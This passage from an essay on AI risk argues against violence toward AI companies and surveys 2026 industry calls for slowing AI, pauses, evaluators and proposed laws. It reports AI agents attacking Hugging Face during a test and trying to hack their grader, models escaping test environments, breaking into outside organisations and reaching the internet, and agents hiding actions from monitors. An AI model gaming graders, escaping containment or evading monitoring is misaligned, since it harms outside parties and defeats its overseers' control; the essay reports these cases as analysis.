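Many philosophers who believe in rights think a right can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, but only if violating it would save those lives. If an attack would only replace one executive with another, it would violate the victim's rights without saving anyone. These views therefore wouldn't justify it, even though extinction would be the largest possible loss.

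Respect for the law is a separate reason not to attack AI companies. Olle Häggström objects that these companies gamble with everyone's lives without asking. A person who attacks them because of a private estimate of the danger does the same on a smaller scale, since billions of people who might disagree about the danger or the remedy have no say. The airstrikes that Yudkowsky proposed are frightening too, but states would carry them out under a public agreement. Laws can be slow and companies can lobby against them, which is a reason to push harder for them. Someone who has lost patience with lawful means can still break a law openly and peacefully, for instance by sitting in front of an office door until the police arrive, and let a court judge them.

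People who consider violence should also allow for the chance that they are wrong. In this dispute, estimates of the risk run from about 1% to near certainty, so many thoughtful people must be badly mistaken. Yudkowsky himself planned to build AGI until 2002. The danger of a mistake grows when many people can each act alone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a thousand people consider an attack, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified. At least one will almost certainly do so, even though 99% judge correctly. A law is safer because many people have to make the same mistake before it passes, and they can repeal it afterwards, while nobody can undo a killing. Anyone who becomes convinced that they personally must hurt someone to save humanity should treat that conviction as a reason to get help and to tell somebody they trust.

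Violence would probably also make catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has a 1% chance of delaying AGI by a month, and that a year's delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. On average, the attack lowers the risk by less than 0.002 points. Now suppose a strict law on AI development would lower the risk by ten points, and disgust at the attack makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass. That raises the risk by 0.1 points, about sixty times the reduction from the delay. Greater pessimism about AI doesn't reverse this result, and if anything makes the law more valuable.

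The events of April 2026 are limited evidence, but they fit this pattern. Nobody at OpenAI announced a slowdown because of the fire, and Platformer predicted that "a few stray bullets" would never stop the spread of AI. PauseAI, meanwhile, was explaining old messages on its forum, and the federal prosecutor promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism. Alexander had warned in 2022 that violence is the quickest way for a movement to lose all its support. Miller, who expected society to treat AI researchers as outcasts, also thought violence would undermine the cause.

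This argument depends on the figures, and someone determined to act can always invent more favorable ones, so it shouldn't be the only argument against an attack. The objections based on rights, law and error would still hold if an attack seemed likely to work.

Sincere belief in a terrible wrong doesn't usually lead to violence. Millions of people believe that abortion kills children, and very few of them have ever attacked a clinic. Some sceptics still take restraint as a sign of insincerity, and say that people who really expected extinction would already be attacking data centres. In the document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama, the writer also treated violence as a test of sincerity, since he wanted to show that he was "fully sincere". Jacob Coxon showed his sincerity five months later by giving up his job.

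## The 2026 calls by AI builders for a slower pace

After the attack on his house in April 2026, Sam Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified. By the end of July he was talking about the need to slow AI down, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic then each halted some of their work, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote two essays in favour of a slower pace. Both companies kept releasing more capable models, so critics asked whether the builders meant what they said.

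### The employees' letter

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, signed by 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. He lists Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now has his own company, among them.

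The signatories feared that if AI can do the research that produces better AI, competition gives every company a reason to let it, and progress may become too fast for people to check. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole industry (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support international work on such tools.

The signatories of the open letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the short text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but described it as preparation for future coordination. An executive could therefore sign the letter without slowing down, as with the 2023 statement on extinction. The signatories did make the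 awkward admission that somebody may need to slow the industry down, which nobody can currently do.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models, which he thought had greatly sped up progress since the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

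He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one mechanism he suggested, a system of checkpoints. A model that reached a set level of ability could not advance further until its makers had shown that it was safe in specified ways.

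Amodei said the pause demanded in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compared it to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive and attack, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to develop the tools that the employees later said were missing.

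Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. That would not address the danger that most worried Amodei, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

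### What the companies stopped

The companies halted quite different things in 2026, and none of them stopped all its work.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Work towards releasing GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier training tasks | Several weeks | Other training, and the release of Claude Fable 5.1 |
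| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | For good, as far as anyone knows | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Research with its existing models |
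| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at spotting misuse | Sales of existing models |

Most of these decisions followed accidents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. Anthropic's came after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set by its users in internal tests. Anthropic said no incident prompted its November delay.

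During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. So even a short pause can help, at least with security, though it is less clear how well the repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behaviour, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the nonprofits hadn't verified this.

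The financial cost of the pauses is unknown, so time is the best measure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, OpenAI's 11-day pause used up about an eighth of it, and six weeks would use up nearly half. But a delay in pretraining need not delay other work by as much, since a company can keep improving a model it has already pretrained. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 shortly before it put new releases on hold.

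Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose by about 8% the morning after Amodei's announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a delay that threatened the company's position should have pushed the price down. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

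### Letting in the evaluators

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is the easiest to check, because it didn't depend on what its rivals did. On 15 October, five weeks after the essay, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public.

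Anthropic has made a good start, though not an entirely willing one. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a lot of control over what reviewers could publish. Each company also chooses its own reviewers. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. With that much business at stake, Accenture has a reason not to upset its client. Anthropic also says that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

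OpenAI was slower. By 19 October it hadn't presented a plan for evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In early December, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was now allowing "at least some form" of evaluators.

### The charge of hypocrisy

In October the campaigner Nathan Calvin asked what Anthropic even was and listed its steps towards faster AI, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, set up a team to design its own chips, and spent enormous sums on using AI to speed up its research. It said Claude now led 26% of its AI development work. It had dropped its pledge to pause, and had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei concedes, however, that a company can influence its rivals' safety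 practices without leading.

Amodei answered by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. It had delayed a model called Mythos, backed a California safety law, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US military. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, but thought that circumstances had forced the company to make some of them.

Both lists can be accurate without making Amodei a hypocrite. A trawler captain might think that overfishing will destroy the fishery and want the government to set quotas, but fish as hard as everyone else until it does. If he alone stopped, the other boats would take his share, the fish would still disappear, and he would go bankrupt. Continuing to fish doesn't make him a hypocrite, because he is asking for a rule that would bind him too, but lobbying privately for a weak quota would. Buying a much larger boat is somewhere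 in between, since he may need it to stay in business, but it also gives the other captains a reason to buy one.

Anthropic's chips and computing deals increase its capacity to build AI. The most serious item on Calvin's list, however, is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that leaked in October, because it concerns the rules that would limit AI companies. Calvin said that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Perhaps the criticism changed his mind. The criticism will lose most of its force if Anthropic's lobbyists now support the stronger version, but it will be hard to answer if they keep working for the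 weaker one.

Whether the industry should slow down doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. His sincerity matters only where people have to rely on his word, which is a good reason to rely on it as little as possible.

### Two firms that could slow down

Two days after the employees' letter, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

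Suppose two firms compete for a business worth 10 points. If they go at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing also endangers everyone, so each firm loses 3 points if one races and 4 if both do. These figures are invented. The table gives the result for one firm, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
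| The firm slows down | 5 | −2 |
| The firm races | 6 | 1 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing down together. The defence of building while asking for restraint is that a firm that slows down alone loses 3 points and removes only a small part of the danger. A law that slowed both firms would make both better off, so each can honestly ask for one.

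Now suppose the danger is greater, as the firms might conclude after an incident like the one in July. Each firm then loses 5 points to it if one races and 6 if both do, and nothing else changes.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The firm slows down | 5 | −4 |
| The firm races | 4 | −1 |

A firm no longer gains by racing against a rival that has slowed down, because the danger outweighs the extra business. As in Katja Grace's halfway game, each firm should now do what the other does. On these figures, a firm should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too, but with that confidence it needs no law or punishment to make it do so. Two firms that prefer a slower pace could still race because each suspects the other of cheating.

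Inspection can solve this problem. Most of the harm in slowing down alone comes from learning too late that a rival is cheating. If inspectors report the cheating early enough, the firm can speed up again and end with about −1 instead of −4. It then risks nothing by slowing down first, even if it hardly trusts the rival. Imperfect inspection also helps. If inspectors catch half of all cheating in time, the firm needs to be 60% sure that its rival will slow down too, and if they catch nine-tenths, 23% is enough.

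It helps even in the first table. There, a firm that races while its rival holds back gets 6 points instead of 5, but it gets only 1 if the rival finds out and speeds up too. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance of getting caught is above one in five.

All this depends on catching the cheat early, and in a hard takeoff a report every few months would come too late. The inspectors would also have to check how much computing power a company was using and for what, because that is what its rivals would want to know. METR is at Anthropic mainly to judge risks and safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training details among the things the company can't publish for commercial reasons. Evaluators could instead confirm that a company had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how it trains its models.

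The companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has proposed tracking how well its newly pretrained models predict text, which an inspector could at least check. But much recent progress comes from training done after pretraining, so a company could stay within a limit on this measure and still advance quickly. An agreement between competitors to produce less may also break antitrust law, so Amodei has asked for limited exemptions.

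### Stopping alone

The people who say that a dangerous lab should simply close aren't interested in its payoffs. Eliezer Yudkowsky may have asked Webmind to close in 2000. The demand got the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander published an essay against it.

Alexander's first choice is for all companies and governments to pause together. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his second choice is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He also wants to keep a third option open, in which the careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can, work on making it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up.

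Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that everyone in a race says this. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compared the third option with an openly nationalist call for American dominance and found the two plans practically the same, since both assume that "we" are the good guys and should therefore get there first. Such a plan can be right for one company even if worse people use the same words, but outsiders can't tell which company is the good one from what it says.

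The third option also needs a lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is already following a plan of this kind and may end up with less than a month to spend on safety. If preparation lowers the risk by two percentage points a year, as earlier examples assumed, a month removes less than 0.2 percentage points. At the fastest rate in Nick Bostrom's scenarios, when researchers have a finished AGI to study, a month would reduce a 20% risk by about 1.9 points. That reduction is worth having, but the company would have to stop on time, and the race to get the lead may have added more risk than the month would remove.

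Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason not to. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, goes further, arguing that a builder on course to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

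His target was a rule that Amodei announced on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend this. Häggström supposed that only six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, which he thought almost too little to discuss. By the same arithmetic, the legal waiting period would give between one year and 18 months, close to the "year or two" that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. So the proposed law roughly meets Amodei's own standard, and the voluntary rule falls far short of it. (Both figures are generous, since the previous model can go on doing research during the wait.)

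Häggström's principle assumes that a delay by one company also delays the disaster. But if Anthropic closed, its rivals could hire its engineers and buy the computing power it had ordered. Those rivals might feel slightly less hurried, but the closure would probably have little direct effect on when superintelligence is built.

The signal might matter much more. Thousands of people would be giving up fortunes because they thought their own work was too dangerous, and no government could easily dismiss that as marketing. The resignation of one engineer, Jacob Coxon, had already done a lot to make the danger a mainstream concern. The careful lab in the invented example lowers the risk by three percentage points. Assuming a strict law would lower it by ten, the lab should close if this would make the law more than 30 percentage points more likely. That is a lot to expect from one announcement,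 particularly since the lab would no longer be there to lobby for the law.

A temporary stop would give up much less. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) says that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops training more capable models, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody follows, it resumes training. If such a pause gave up a tenth of the lab's three points, it would need to raise the chance of the law by only three points.

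Irving doubts that a company would more readily promise to stop if the others do, because it would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A company that has visibly stopped gives the others clearer evidence. A pause that ends if nobody follows also suits the second payoff table, where each firm is waiting for the other to move. The companies' actual pauses show that they can stop and restart, but none of them publicly invited the others to join. Amodei says he hopes others will copy Anthropic's measures. He also says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't say what would convince him.

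### Rules written by the leader

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a race but asked who should set the pace. He observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares when it called for restraint. An equal slowdown for everyone would keep the leader ahead. Rules that require large legal and safety departments are also easier for rich companies to follow. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made that complaint about the November proposals, and added that Amodei had thought a lot about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

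The suspicion that these calls serve the leading companies is reasonable, but the companies' positions only partly fit it. If a slower pace helped only the leaders, the companies that were behind should have opposed it. Zuckerberg more or less did, but Musk, whose company was also behind, supported Amodei. Rules that apply only to the most capable models also leave small companies alone until they catch up. Of Anthropic's proposals, the one to override state laws would probably have helped incumbents most, and Amodei now says he opposes overriding them in most areas. The way to deal with a self-interested adviser is to have someone else write the law, and Karpf's argument supports this better than it supports ignoring the advice.

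### Washington and the accord

The US government was the obvious body to bind all the American companies at once, but in September President Trump refused. According to Alberto, he said, "Whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media described Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This was partly fair, because Amodei had called for a slowdown while also supporting tighter limits on China's access to chips.

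The US government had already used its powers to slow model releases that year. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. The government was therefore willing to delay particular models that worried it, but not to limit how fast companies develop new ones.

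On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, but it may still be useful, since a later agreement on speed would need inspectors who already knew the companies well.

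In November Amodei outlined further rules he wanted from Congress. They would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, let the government block unsafe models, and stop companies from advancing past set thresholds until they had met safety standards. Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass a law on AI development, but Trump can veto it.
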